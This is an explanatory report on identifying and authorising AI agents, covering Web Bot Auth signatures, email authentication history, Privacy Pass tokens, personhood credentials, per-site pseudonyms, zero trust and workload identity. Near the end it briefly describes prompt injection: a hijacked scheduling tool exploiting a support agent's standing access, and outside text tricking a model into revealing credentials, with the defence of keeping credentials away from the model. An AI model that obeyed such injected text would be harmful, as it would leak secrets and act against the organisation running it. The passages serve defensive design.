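Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. According to Rijo (*Explaining Web Bot Auth*, 2026), Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it doesn't check whether it has seen a signature before. A site could check by requiring a random number in each signature and refusing any number it had already seen. In July 2026, Singh reported finding no verifier that did this (*Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*). The check is awkward for a large network because all its servers would have to consult and update the same record. For now, protection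 against replay depends mostly on short expiry times, which the agent's operator chooses.

A stolen private key is worse than a copied request, because the thief can sign new requests. The protocol has no way to cancel a key immediately. The operator removes it from the directory and waits for each site to refresh its stored copy, so the thief's window is

exposure = time to notice the theft + time sites keep their copy

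The sample directory in the draft lets sites keep a copy of it for a day. If the operator noticed a key theft after two hours, the thief could use the key for up to 26 hours. Singh's software tells sites to refresh their copy every five minutes, which would cut that to just over two hours. How quickly the operator notices the theft would then matter far more than the protocol.

An operator with a bad record can also start again under another name. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, and they say the protocol is for honest clients that want sites to recognize them. A new domain costs perhaps $10. If a shop allows an unknown name 10,000 requests before judging it, each request costs the abuser a tenth of a cent, but if it allows only 100, each costs 10 cents. The shop can therefore make abuse more expensive by lowering the limit, but it must then hold honest new operators to the same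 limit.

Even that calculation is optimistic if the shop counts subdomains as separate names, since a domain's owner can create as many as they like for free. If the shop groups subdomains together, it may punish unrelated agents that share a host.

### Agents that don't sign

The shop can't infer much from a missing signature, because people's browsers don't send Web Bot Auth signatures either. Meunier and Major state that an unsigned request is not evidence that the sender is automated, human or hiding something.

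Signing can still reduce false alarms. The shop in the earlier example had a million visits, of which 50,000 were abusive and another 50,000 came from customers' agents. Its detector flagged 104,000 visits, and 54% of them were innocent. If 80% of the customers' agents signed and the shop exempted them from the detector, it would flag 66,000 visits, of which 28% would be innocent, and still catch the same number of abusive visits. This assumes that no abuser comes through a signing agent, which is unlikely to stay true once signing earns an exemption.

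Operators need a reason to sign requests, and sites don't always give them one. In Wang and colleagues' test of Cloudflare's free controls, Manus probably lost access because it identified itself. An operator that expects this treatment would do better to leave its requests unsigned and look like Chrome. Most of the legitimate agent sessions in Arkose's data had no verified identity, which suggests that operators had not yet found identification worthwhile or had no practical way to do it.

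### Who uses Web Bot Auth

Cloudflare published the proposal in May 2025, and the IETF approved a working group for it that October. The group planned to send its main specifications in April 2026 to the committee that approves IETF standards, but it missed that date. It did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft as its own document until September 1, 2026, and at that point it had not yet submitted the draft for approval.

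Companies have adopted it anyway. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists OpenAI as signing its agent traffic and Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, as signing by default. Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai check signatures for the sites they serve. Rijo notes that Visa and Mastercard have built payment protocols for agents on the same foundation.

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that the company is testing the protocol on some of its hosted agents and doesn't yet sign all their requests. Google advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS (which looks up the domain name behind an address) and user-agent strings. A site that rejected every unsigned request from visitors identifying themselves as Google agents would therefore block some real Google agents.

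The draft also changed the format of the Signature-Agent line, but Singh found that at least one major verifier still accepted only the old format. An agent that followed the draft exactly would have failed that verifier's check. Problems like this usually disappear as a standard settles, so they are a minor objection to the design.

### What email shows about signing

Email providers have been authenticating senders by domain for about twenty years, so email is the best available test of what signing achieves. They use three standards. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sender is on it. With DKIM, the sending server signs the message, and the receiver looks up the public key in the domain's public records. Web Bot Auth is very similar to DKIM. DMARC requires a domain that passed one of these checks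 to match the one in the "From" line the reader sees, and it lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject mail that fails.

Adoption of email authentication looked much higher when counted by messages than by servers, because the few large senders that had adopted it sent most of the mail. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) found that Gmail could authenticate about 94% of its incoming messages through SPF or DKIM, but only 1.1% of more than 700,000 mail servers outside the largest providers had a DMARC policy.

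Agent traffic is also highly concentrated. Agents run by Meta and OpenAI make most of the requests, so those two companies could sign most of this traffic without help from thousands of smaller operators.

Spammers could authenticate their email too, so authentication didn't separate good senders from bad ones. A spammer only has to register a domain and publish the right records. In 2004, soon after SPF appeared, the security company CipherTrust reported that more spam than legitimate mail was passing SPF checks.

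Authentication did provide a reliable name to attach a record to. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail used SPF and an early relative of DKIM to identify the sending domain, then scored the domain on whether its earlier mail had been spam. A forger could no longer use a bank's good reputation, and a spammer who authenticated with their own domain built up a bad one. A verified name was of little use without such a reputation.

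In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to authenticate their email with SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Gmail applied this to anyone sending at least 5,000 messages a day to its users. Google later reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 65%, or 265 billion messages over the year. The drop is good evidence that a dominant receiver can make senders authenticate, but much weaker evidence that spam fell, because a spammer who starts signing also reduces the number of unauthenticated messages. Both companies also capped spam complaints, at 0.3% of messages in Gmail's case, which would have been unnecessary if authentication were enough to stop spam.

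The effect on small mail servers is harder to measure. Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021), in *Who's Got Your Mail?*, found that a handful of providers handled a large and growing share of domains' email. The programmer Carlos Fenollosa wrote in 2022 that he had given up on his personal mail server after 23 years because large providers kept discarding its messages. That is one person's experience, and many organizations moved to Google or Microsoft simply because it was easier. Still, a small sender that authenticates its mail correctly may send too little of it to earn a good reputation.

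### Where the comparison with agents fails

As with DKIM, abusers will probably sign too, and signatures will probably be useful mainly because sites can keep records on the names behind them. Web Bot Auth is stronger than DKIM in one respect, because a signature works only at the site it names. A DKIM signature doesn't cover the addresses a server delivers to, so spammers have sent themselves one message through a reputable provider and then re-sent the signed copy to huge numbers of people.

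But Gmail could require authentication because all its incoming mail comes from mail servers, whose administrators can set it up. A shop that refused unsigned requests would turn away most of its customers, because they use ordinary browsers that don't sign. Web Bot Auth also has no equivalent of DMARC's request to reject failures, so an operator can't use it to announce that all its agents sign and that any unsigned visitor using its name is a fake.

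Email providers also have an easier time judging senders. They can put a doubtful message in the spam folder, and their users report the mistakes. A shop has to respond within moments, and it may not learn that an order was fraudulent until the cardholder disputes it weeks later. Google suggests that sites that need to respond quickly serve the page first, check the signature afterwards, and penalize later requests if it fails, which is reasonable for a product page but not for a payment.

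Finally, a company's email domain usually identifies one organization, while an agent operator's domain may cover millions of unrelated customers. Honest users and scammers also share large mail domains such as gmail.com, but an email at least shows which mailbox it came from. A shop that sees only agent.example has to give Ana and a thief the same reputation.

### Who decides which signed agents to trust?

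Few sites will investigate thousands of operators themselves, so many will rely on someone else's list. Cloudflare keeps two lists, one of verified bots and one of signed agents. It approves verified bots, such as search crawlers, by hand, according to its *Bot Traffic Worldwide*. Lee defines signed agents as agents that act at a user's direction, comply with Cloudflare's policy, and run on a platform that signs their requests.

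Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that this makes Cloudflare a gatekeeper. Operators have to apply, meet its policy and generate enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes those whose traffic drops off. The article accepts that this is sensible quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but the effects reach well beyond them. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, including 36% of the most-visited sites. An operator that Cloudflare turns down could have trouble getting access to much of the web, even though each site remains free to let it in.

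Small operators have the most to lose. Singh argues that curated lists can handle tens of well-known services but not hundreds of thousands of independent developers, many of whom have no stable domain where they can publish a key. They can run their agents on a platform that signs for them, but if they leave it, they lose that identity and any access that came with it.

Singh's alternative is a hosted directory, in which a company publishes public keys for many operators while each operator keeps its own private key. Singh works for Airlock Protocol and has built software for such directories, and so has a stake in the proposal, but email and web hosting already work in much the same way. However, at least one widely used verification programme treats each directory as a single agent, so one badly behaved operator could ruin the reputation of all the others unless the host gave each a separate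 subdomain.

Open registries might also reduce the influence of any single list. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each operator publish a "card" with its agent's name, contact details, purpose and expected request rate. A registry is a list of links to these cards, and anyone could maintain one in a public file. This would make agents easier to find but not more trustworthy, because operators write their own cards. A site would still need a reason to believe one registry over another.

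The IETF group has had this worry from the beginning. An early *DRAFT Charter* warned against creating new "choke points" around the identity of software other than browsers. The approved charter asks the group to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and to address the effects on the web's openness in a guidance document. The group planned to submit that document in August 2026 but didn't adopt any document until September.

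Cloudflare replies that nobody has to use its services. In *Building an open Agentic Internet*, Galilee, Papper and Galloni describe the company as "one option, not the whole stack". They stress that anyone can implement the specifications and that site owners can choose their own identity providers.

The reply is correct that a shop can fetch an agent's key and check its signature without Cloudflare's permission, and that a rival can offer the same service. But the objection is mostly about the lists, and an open protocol doesn't determine whose list sites use. SPF, DKIM and DMARC are open standards too, and Gmail and Yahoo could still set the terms for bulk senders because they controlled so many inboxes. Cloudflare's position is weaker than theirs in one way, because its customers can overrule it on their own sites. How much that helps a small operator depends on how many customers change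 the default settings.

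## What can a site learn about the person behind an agent?

When Ana and a thief both use the same operator's agents, a shop can treat them differently only if it learns something about the person each agent works for.

What a site needs to learn about the person behind an agent depends on what the site is trying to do. A newspaper that offers three free articles a month needs to know that its readers are separate people, not one script visiting a thousand times. A hotel may want to recognize returning guests, which Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* lists among the problems merchants face with agents. A shop may want to block someone who uses a popular agent to test stolen cards without blocking the agent's other users. Existing tools often can't do this. Cloudflare notes in a post on anonymous credentials that a site that blocks the source of an attack may block a whole agent platform,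 including people who just want to order pizza.

None of these sites needs a name. The hotel could recognize its guest by a number that identifies them only at that hotel. The sites may not need to know whether a human is present, either. Cloudflare (2026) argued in *Moving past bots vs. humans* that telling bots from humans doesn't solve sites' problems, because they want some bots and don't want some humans.

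### How a token can vouch for someone without naming them

Privacy Pass lets one company vouch for a visitor to another without giving either a way to trace the visitor through the token. Davidson, Goldberg and colleagues introduced it in *Privacy Pass* (2018), partly to spare users of VPNs and the Tor anonymity network from constant CAPTCHAs. The IETF published the current standard in June 2024 as RFCs 9576 to 9578. It works like this:

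1. The shop sends Ana's browser a challenge that names an issuer, a company whose tokens the shop accepts.
2. The browser picks a long random number, combines it with the challenge, and disguises ("blinds") the result.
3. An attester checks something about Ana, for example that she has solved a CAPTCHA or has an account in good standing.
4. If she passes, the issuer signs the blinded number.
5. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and signature together are the token.
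6. The browser redeems the token by sending it to the shop. The shop checks the signature with the issuer's public key and records the number so that nobody can use the token again.

The blinding is the clever part. In one version, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It signs a number m by calculating m^d mod N, where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. Raising the signature to the power e gives m back, so anyone can check it. To hide m, the browser picks a random r and sends the issuer

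B = m × r^e mod N

The issuer returns B^d mod N, which equals m^d × r mod N because the powers d and e cancel. The browser divides by r to get m^d, a signature on a number the issuer never saw.

An example with small numbers shows why nobody can trace the token. Suppose N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and Ana's browser picks m = 5 and r = 2. The browser calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, divides by 33, and sends the issuer the remainder, 7. The issuer calculates 7⁷ mod 33 and returns 28. The browser divides 28 by r to get 14, then sends the shop 5 and 14. The shop confirms that 14³ mod 33 is 5.

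If the issuer and the shop later compare records, the issuer has 7 and 28, and the shop has 5 and 14. But a different visitor with m = 8 and r = 14 would also have sent the issuer a 7. For any token and any blinded number there is some r that connects them, so the records can't show which belongs with which, even to someone with unlimited computing power. (Real systems use an N of more than 600 digits, but that is to stop forgery.)

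There are other ways to trace Ana. If only one person fetched a token at 3:02 and the shop received one a second later, the timing may identify her. A dishonest issuer could sign her tokens with a special key, so browsers need a way to check that the issuer uses the same key for everyone. If Ana logs in to the shop, the shop knows who she is anyway.

Apple launched Private Access Tokens, the best-known use of Privacy Pass, in 2022. Apple acts as the attester and checks the device and its Apple account, while companies such as Cloudflare and Fastly issue the tokens. Apple doesn't learn which site Ana is visiting, and the site learns only that the token came from a genuine Apple device. The token is little evidence that Ana is there, because an agent operating Safari on her Mac could obtain the same one. Her hosted agent on a rented Linux machine could not, although it also works for her.

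Galilee and colleagues describe a newer scheme, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), that would suit hosted agents better. Cloudflare announced it with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows Ana from her logins or purchases issues an anonymous token that vouches for her based on that history instead of her hardware. Her agent then presents the token at other sites.

In a statement carried by Pipeline, Mozilla's Bobby Holley presented PACT as a replacement for the paywalls, identity checks and invasive tracking that sites are adopting against automated traffic. But someone who is new to the internet, or who avoids accounts for privacy, may have no history that would lead a site to vouch for them. *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox Developing Next-Gen Privacy Pass* notes the risk that some users won't get a token, but adds that earlier discussions among Google and Mozilla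 developers suggest they don't aim to exclude particular hardware or browsers. Sites could also ask for more proof over time. PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'* quotes a warning that once sites can verify anonymous proofs, "what gets proven can expand", and gives the example of requiring a Google account.

Basic Privacy Pass tokens are also too anonymous for some purposes. A shop can't tell whether two tokens both came from Ana or from two different people, so it can't recognize her when she returns or ban her. It can only rely on the attester or issuer to limit how many tokens each person gets.

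Anonymous Credit Tokens, a design proposed to the IETF, would let a site penalize an abuser it can't identify. Suppose a site gives each customer of an agent platform 10 credits. Each request spends one, and the site refunds it if the request was harmless. The agent proves that it has enough credit without revealing its balance or its user. After 10 abusive requests the abuser has no credit left, while a user whose requests are all harmless can continue indefinitely. But the site has to detect the abuse before it refunds the credit, which is possible for a flood of junk messages but not for a card payment that the cardholder disputes weeks later. The penalty also works only if the abuser can't get another 10 credits by opening a new account.

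### One credential per person

Personhood credentials address that last problem. Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues proposed in *Personhood Credentials* (2024) that an issuer give each person at most one credential, which shows that the holder is a real person without revealing which one. The holder would have a different pseudonym at each site, and the sites and the issuer could not link those pseudonyms even if they pooled their records.

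In a typical design, Ana's phone holds a secret number and calculates

pseudonym = Hash(secret, name of the site)

It also produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the site that the secret belongs to someone on the issuer's list and reveals nothing else about the secret. Ana gets the same pseudonym each time she returns to a site, so the site can recognize her, count her visits or ban her. She can't escape a ban by signing up again, because she has only one secret. Adler and colleagues suggested that an AI assistant could use such a credential to show that it acts for a real person.

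The one-per-person rule applies to each issuer separately. If a site accepts credentials from five unconnected issuers, one person may get five pseudonyms there. A single issuer would avoid this but could lock people out of much of the internet by refusing them credentials.

World ID is the largest scheme built for this purpose. It comes from World, formerly Worldcoin, whose founders include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. A device called the Orb photographs a person's eyes and converts the iris pattern into a code. World compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled and refuses anyone whose code matches.

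These comparisons have to be extremely accurate. If two different people's codes match with probability f, and n people have enrolled, then a newcomer falsely matches about n × f of them. Apple says a random stranger has a less than one in a million chance of unlocking someone's phone with Face ID. That is accurate enough for a phone, but at one in a million, a newcomer to a list of 12 million people would falsely match about 12 of them. To turn away fewer than one newcomer in 1,000 by mistake, the system would need a false-match rate below about one in 12 billion. World scans irises mainly because it needs this accuracy, and irises vary more than faces.

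World says it had enrolled about 12 million people when it launched in the United States in May 2025, up from about 2 million in July 2023. Twelve million is about one in 700 of the world's people, so a shop that required a World ID would have lost almost all its customers.

Regulators in several countries have objected to how World enrolled people. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting data in March 2024, after complaints that it had scanned minors, gave people too little information and didn't let them withdraw consent. Two months later, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ruled that the face and iris images were unnecessary and that keeping them for up to ten years was excessive. Brazil's regulator stopped World from paying people for scans in January 2025, saying payment could interfere with free consent.

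World could fix most of these problems by changing its procedures, but deletion is harder. In December 2024, Bavaria's regulator ordered World to provide a deletion process that complied with European law, and World appealed. Any such scheme has to keep some trace of everyone who has enrolled so that it can refuse second enrolments. If Ana can erase her trace completely, she can enrol again and get a new pseudonym everywhere. World says that it has split the iris codes into encrypted shares held by separate organizations, so that no single organization has anyone's full code. This greatly reduces the damage from a leak, but the system can still recognize Ana's eyes if she tries to enrol again.

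### What if the holder isn't the one using it?

Even perfect enrolment proves only that a person once obtained the credential. Ana can give it to her agent, lend it to her brother or sell it. In May 2023, the Chinese news site BlockBeats reported that sellers were asking $30 or less for World IDs verified by people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya.

An issuer can make this harder by locking the secret into one phone or checking the holder's face at each use. World's app can compare a selfie with the photograph from enrolment. But an agent couldn't work overnight if a shop required a selfie for every request. The shop could require one only for expensive purchases, where Ana might expect to approve the payment anyway. This would stop someone who had stolen her phone, but not someone who paid her to take selfies on demand, as spammers paid people to solve CAPTCHAs.

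Credentials can still limit the scale of abuse. At $30 each, a thousand fake accounts on a site that allows one per person would cost $30,000, compared with about $1 for a thousand CAPTCHA solutions in 2010. Few people would pay $30 to post a fake review. A ban is also harder to evade, because the abuser has to buy another person's credential to return.

The protection weakens when the buyer can spread the cost of a credential over many accounts. Sites can't see where else a credential has been used, so someone who opened accounts on 1,000 sites with each one would pay 3 cents per account. Some abuse is profitable even at the full price. If a ticket site allows each person four tickets and a tout makes $50 on each, the tout makes $200 per credential from one concert and can use the same credentials for the next.

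A per-person limit can therefore replace some of the limits that human slowness used to put on the use of a site. If Ana runs 100 copies of her agent, together they still get three free newspaper articles. The limit works even if she doesn't know what her agents are doing. Because they can use her personhood credential without her knowledge, it can't show that she wanted a particular purchase. She would have to authorize the purchase separately, for instance with an access token.

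### Cloudflare's proposals

Most shops can't yet ask agents for any of these credentials. In November 2026, Cloudflare proposed rules for hosted agents and offered its customers some controls to use in the meantime. Its position paper, by Bryan Becker, starts from the "Intermediation Principle". As Rijo quotes it, the business relationship between users and sites, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A shop should be able to recognize Ana, serve her and hold her responsible when she uses an agent, just as it could if she visited the site herself. The agent and its operator should be accountable too, since an agent can do things that no person could.

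The principle is sensible for purchases. If Ana would have to pay for a kettle she ordered herself, she should also have to pay for one her agent orders. The principle gives less guidance on browsing, because people who browse for themselves often don't identify themselves. A shop normally sees Ana's approximate location and some traits of her device, and she can change both. If operators replaced those vague clues with a permanent customer number, shops would know more about her than before, which the principle, taken literally, doesn't justify.

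Cloudflare allows for degrees of identification with a four-level scale of user identity. It also announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, which will take the work to the IETF. Rijo reports that the coalition's members are unnamed, so it isn't clear whether the large agent operators support it. Their support matters most because they are the ones who know which customer sent each agent. The coalition may also need a new IETF working group, because the Web Bot Auth group's charter rules out authenticating end users.

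The Hashed User ID is already available to some of Cloudflare's customers. Lee introduced it in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* as a general tool against account fraud. When someone logs in to a site that has turned the feature on, Cloudflare's network converts the username into a code. The same username always gives the same code on that site but a different one on any other site. Lee states that Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username itself. According to Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection*, a site can use the code to review an account's locations, devices and browsers, and to block that one account.

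This gives a shop an alternative to blocking a whole agent platform. Suppose 1,000 of its customers use Muse and one of them is testing stolen cards. The shop can block that account's code and keep serving the other 999. According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), the controls released in November also show which agents have acted for each account. If an account that has only used one agent logs in through another, a fraud analyst has a reason to look more closely.

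A shop learns nothing new about who Ana is from the code, though, because it already has her username. The code doesn't exist until someone logs in, so a site can't use it to distinguish between agents that are only reading pages. It also identifies an account, not a person. Someone with ten accounts gets ten codes, although Lee argues that creating believable accounts slows attackers down more than changing IP addresses. And if a thief is using Ana's stolen password, blocking the code locks Ana out as well. This is probably common, since Lee reports that 41% of logins across Cloudflare's network used credentials that had already leaked, though not all of those logins were by thieves. Cloudflare describes as future work the problem of how an agent could carry information about its user to a site where that user has no account.

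### What could others learn by combining records?

An identifier that helps a shop hold Ana responsible could also help others track her. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that different services could use agent identifiers to link a person's activities. Tracking companies already do this with web browsing, but an agent's requests may reveal more because they can include the person's goal and constraints. In Flanagan's example, a browsing record shows that someone looked at several airlines, while an agent's instructions might show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount, and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out.

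The usual distinction between bots and people doesn't fit personal agents well. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarizes Cloudflare's view that search crawlers and other large, known services need little privacy and can accept a public identity. A personal agent also comes from a large, known service, but its tasks are as private as its user's own browsing.

Suppose Ana uses the same agent to look for a new job and manage her multiple sclerosis. The table compares what others would record if the agent had one identifier for the whole internet and if it had a separate pseudonym for each site.

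| Ana's errand | One global identifier | A pseudonym for each site |
|---|---|---|
| Search a job board | A71 is looking for work | K20 is looking for work |
| Refill a prescription | A71 takes a drug for multiple sclerosis | P93 takes a drug for multiple sclerosis |
| Book a hotel near an interview | A71 will be in Boston on Tuesday | H55 will be in Boston on Tuesday |
| Check holiday allowance on her employer's staff site | A71 is Ana | T08 is Ana |

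With a global identifier, Ana's employer can look up A71 in records bought from a data broker and learn that she is ill and wants to leave. No break-in is needed, and no single site has revealed her name along with her diagnosis. If each site gets a separate pseudonym instead, T08 doesn't appear in anyone else's records. OpenID Connect, a widely used login standard, already lets a login provider give each site a different identifier for the same person.

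Pseudonyms help much less once Ana gives two sites the same email address, card number or delivery address. They can also fail when few people could be behind the visits. If Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users in the US and Canada were spread evenly, a town of 100,000 would have about 650. If a clinic and a recruiter in that town compared when Muse visited their sites, they might well be able to pick out Ana despite her pseudonyms.

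The main drawback of separate pseudonyms is that a site can't see how a customer behaved elsewhere. Someone who defrauds one shop looks new to the next, and could do the same at 1,000 shops. A global identifier would fix that, but it would expose every honest customer to the employer's lookup. A shop can instead report the pseudonym to the agent's operator, which knows whose it is and can suspend the customer everywhere. This depends on the operator investigating complaints against people who pay it.

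Chan, Kolt, Wills and colleagues proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) that each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session, have an ID linked to information about the system, such as its safety certifications and past incidents. With the ID, an investigator would know whom to investigate after an accident, and someone facing a malfunctioning agent would know whom to ask to shut it down. They thought IDs were most justified where AI systems could have large effects, for example when making financial transactions.

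In 2024, an ID for each session would have revealed little about the user, because every session would have had a different one. But a personal agent like Muse or a dot works for one person for months, so its permanent ID is in practice an ID for its owner. An operator could avoid this by giving the agent a new ID for each task and keeping a private record of which customer each ID belonged to. Flanagan similarly notes that a site can confirm an agent's authority to do something without necessarily learning who granted it.

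Every arrangement that depends on the operator's records protects Ana from the sites but not from the operator. Meta or OpenAI would know about both the job search and the prescription, because its agent would have handled both. A local agent could keep the secret behind Ana's pseudonyms on her own computer, but if it sends the pages it reads to a language model in the cloud, the company running the model may also learn about both.

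## How do zero trust and workload identity apply to agents?

Companies also run their own agents on internal systems that hold payroll, customer records and payment details. Suppose the shop that sells Ana her kettle has an agent that reads sales figures and orders new stock. The shop knows far more about this agent than about Ana's, because it chose the software, controls the machine and can decide in advance what the agent may access. Two established security approaches rely on this control. Zero trust governs how the shop decides each access request, and workload identity gives each running program a name that other programs can verify.

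### No trust for being inside the network

Companies used to protect their systems mainly with a firewall around the internal network. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) compares this to an airport, where passengers go through security once and everyone in the boarding area counts as safe. An intruder who gets past the firewall can move easily between systems. Under zero trust, the company checks each request against a policy and gives it no trust based on its network location.

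The paper is the US standards agency NIST's main publication on the subject, also known as SP 800-207. It sets out seven tenets, which it describes as ideals that few organizations will meet in full:

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication needs the same protection, whether it starts inside or outside the company's network.
3. The company grants access to one resource for one session, with the fewest permissions the task needs.
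4. The policy takes account of current facts, such as who is asking, from what software and machine, at what time, and whether this is normal behaviour for them.
5. The company monitors the security of every device and program it owns or lets in.
6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and the company repeats them as circumstances change.
7. The company collects data about its systems and traffic and uses it to improve its security.

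A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which sends the resulting instructions. A request from the shop's stock agent would go through them like this:

1. The agent asks for last week's kettle sales. The request reaches the enforcement point, a gateway in front of the sales database.
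2. The gateway holds the request and sends its details to the decision point.
3. The policy engine checks who is asking, whether the agent's machine has its security updates, and whether the policy lets the stock agent read sales figures. It logs the decision.
4. If the answer is yes, the policy administrator issues a credential for the session and tells the gateway to open a connection to the database.
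5. The gateway passes the data along, monitors the connection, and closes it if the engine withdraws its approval.

If the agent then requests payroll records, the process starts again, and this time the engine denies the request because no rule lets the stock agent read payroll. A firewall around the network would not have affected either request, since both came from inside.

The third tenet requires a check for each session, but Rose and colleagues accept that the check may have happened only "sometime recently". Relying on an earlier check is riskier with agents than with people. A person might click a few dozen times in a session, while an agent can make thousands of requests, and something it reads during the session can change what it tries to do.

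*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other agencies, describes a hypothetical company that gives its customer-support agent broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over a scheduling tool that the agent uses. Because the agent still relies on its start-up approval, the attacker can reach account-management functions that should have required a new check. The agencies therefore recommend making an authorization decision for every request.

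Even frequent checks won't stop someone who has valid credentials and stays within their permissions. Rose and colleagues concede that an attacker with a human-resources employee's login and laptop may still get into the employee database. The decision point is also a new weak spot, because the whole company could be unable to work if it went offline. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial products. The project showed that companies can put the design into practice, but it didn't show how many attacks the design prevents.

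### How a program gets a name

The policy engine has to identify who or what is making a request. A person can type a password and confirm the login on a phone, but a program usually can't, so developers often give it an API key, a long secret string that the program keeps in a file and sends with every request. Anyone who copies the key can use it, as with a cookie.

A workload is any running piece of software. Workload identity replaces the stored secret with a name that the company's own infrastructure certifies. The most established standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). A SPIFFE name consists of a trust domain, which usually represents an organization, and a path within it. The stock agent's name might be `spiffe://shop.example/stock-agent`.

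SPIRE, a program that implements SPIFFE, checks the machine first and then the process running on it:

1. An administrator registers a rule, for example that a process running from a certain program file, under a certain user account, on certain machines, is the stock agent.
2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is on. On a rented cloud machine, it can present a description of the machine that the cloud company has signed. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)
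3. When the stock agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, which user account it runs under and which file it came from, and compares the answers with the registered rules.
4. If they match, the helper generates a private and a public key, and the server signs a certificate linking the public key to the stock agent's name. The helper gives the certificate and the private key to the agent.
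5. The certificate lasts an hour by default. About halfway through, the helper gets a new one with new keys. If the administrator has deleted the rule by then, the agent gets nothing.

Nobody has to give the stock agent a first password, because the evidence comes from the cloud company and the operating system.

When the stock agent connects to the sales database, they use mutual TLS to prove their identities to each other. They exchange certificates, and each checks that a server it trusts signed the other's certificate and that the certificate hasn't expired. Each also signs data specific to that connection with its private key, which proves that it holds the key and not just a copy of the certificate. Finally, each checks that the other's name is one it should be talking to. On the ordinary web, only the site proves its identity this way, so Ana's browser checks the shop's certificate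 but the shop doesn't ask her for one.

### What does a thief get?

Suppose the gateway limits the stock agent to one request a second, a thief copies the agent's credential from a log file, and the shop takes 30 days to notice.

| What the thief copies | How long it works | Most requests the thief can make |
|---|---|---|
| API key with no expiry date | 30 days | 2,592,000 |
| Access token valid for one hour | Up to 1 hour | 3,600 |
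| Access token valid for 10 minutes | Up to 10 minutes | 600 |
| Certificate without its private key | Not at all | 0 |

The thief can use the credential until it expires or the shop cancels it. If the credential is short-lived, it hardly matters how slowly the shop notices the theft. Short lifetimes are valuable because people handle API keys carelessly. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post about agent identity, notes that companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

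Ten minutes may still be enough time for a thief to misuse a stolen credential. A single request could export the whole customer list if the agent's permissions allow it, so the shop also needs to keep those permissions narrow. Short lifetimes do little against an attacker who controls the agent's machine, because that attacker can keep getting new credentials from the helper.

Short lifetimes make the shop more dependent on the server that issues credentials. If certificates last 10 minutes and the helper renews them after five, some agents will lose access once the server has been down for five minutes, and all of them will after ten. With one-hour certificates, the shop has at least half an hour to fix the server before agents start losing access.

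### The proposal to treat agents as workloads

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* that an AI agent is a workload and can use existing identity standards. Their employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the login company Okta. They wrote the draft for the IETF's WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) working group, whose identifiers generalize SPIFFE names. In the minutes of a June meeting (IETF, *WIMSE Interim*, 2026), Kasselman blames an "illusion that everything is new" for the tendency to invent special protocols for AI.

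The draft describes an Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS, made up of layers that each depend on the ones below. From the bottom up, they are:

| Layer | What it does for the stock agent |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Gives it exactly one name |
| Credentials | Tie the name to a key and expire after a short time |
| Provisioning | Checks the agent and its surroundings, then issues and renews its credentials |
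| Authentication | Proves its name to databases, tools and the language model it uses |
| Authorization | Determines what it may do, mainly through OAuth access tokens |
| Monitoring | Records what it did and for whom, and reduces its access if the risk rises |

Policy and compliance apply to all six layers. For authentication, the draft recommends mutual TLS or signed requests. Signatures help when a proxy sits between the agent and the database, because the database's TLS connection then ends at the proxy and identifies only the proxy. One of the recommended signing methods uses the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth.

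Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys "an antipattern", a common solution that causes more trouble than it solves. The keys don't identify the program using them, usually stay valid for a long time, and are hard to replace.

The draft also forbids the language model from accessing the agent's credentials. The model reads text from outside, which might trick it into revealing them (prompt injection), so the surrounding program has to hold them instead. This rule appeared in July, after the reviewer Yaron Sheffer asked for it. In a reply that quotes Sheffer's comments, *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, Bu (2026) suggests going further by having a separate component hold the keys, check each request from the model against a policy, and refuse any that break it.

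The draft doesn't define a policy format or compliance criteria, on the grounds that these vary too much between organizations. It says existing standards may need more work before an agent can ask its user for approval mid-task. It also doesn't explain how to turn an instruction like "keep kettles in stock" into a list of permissions.

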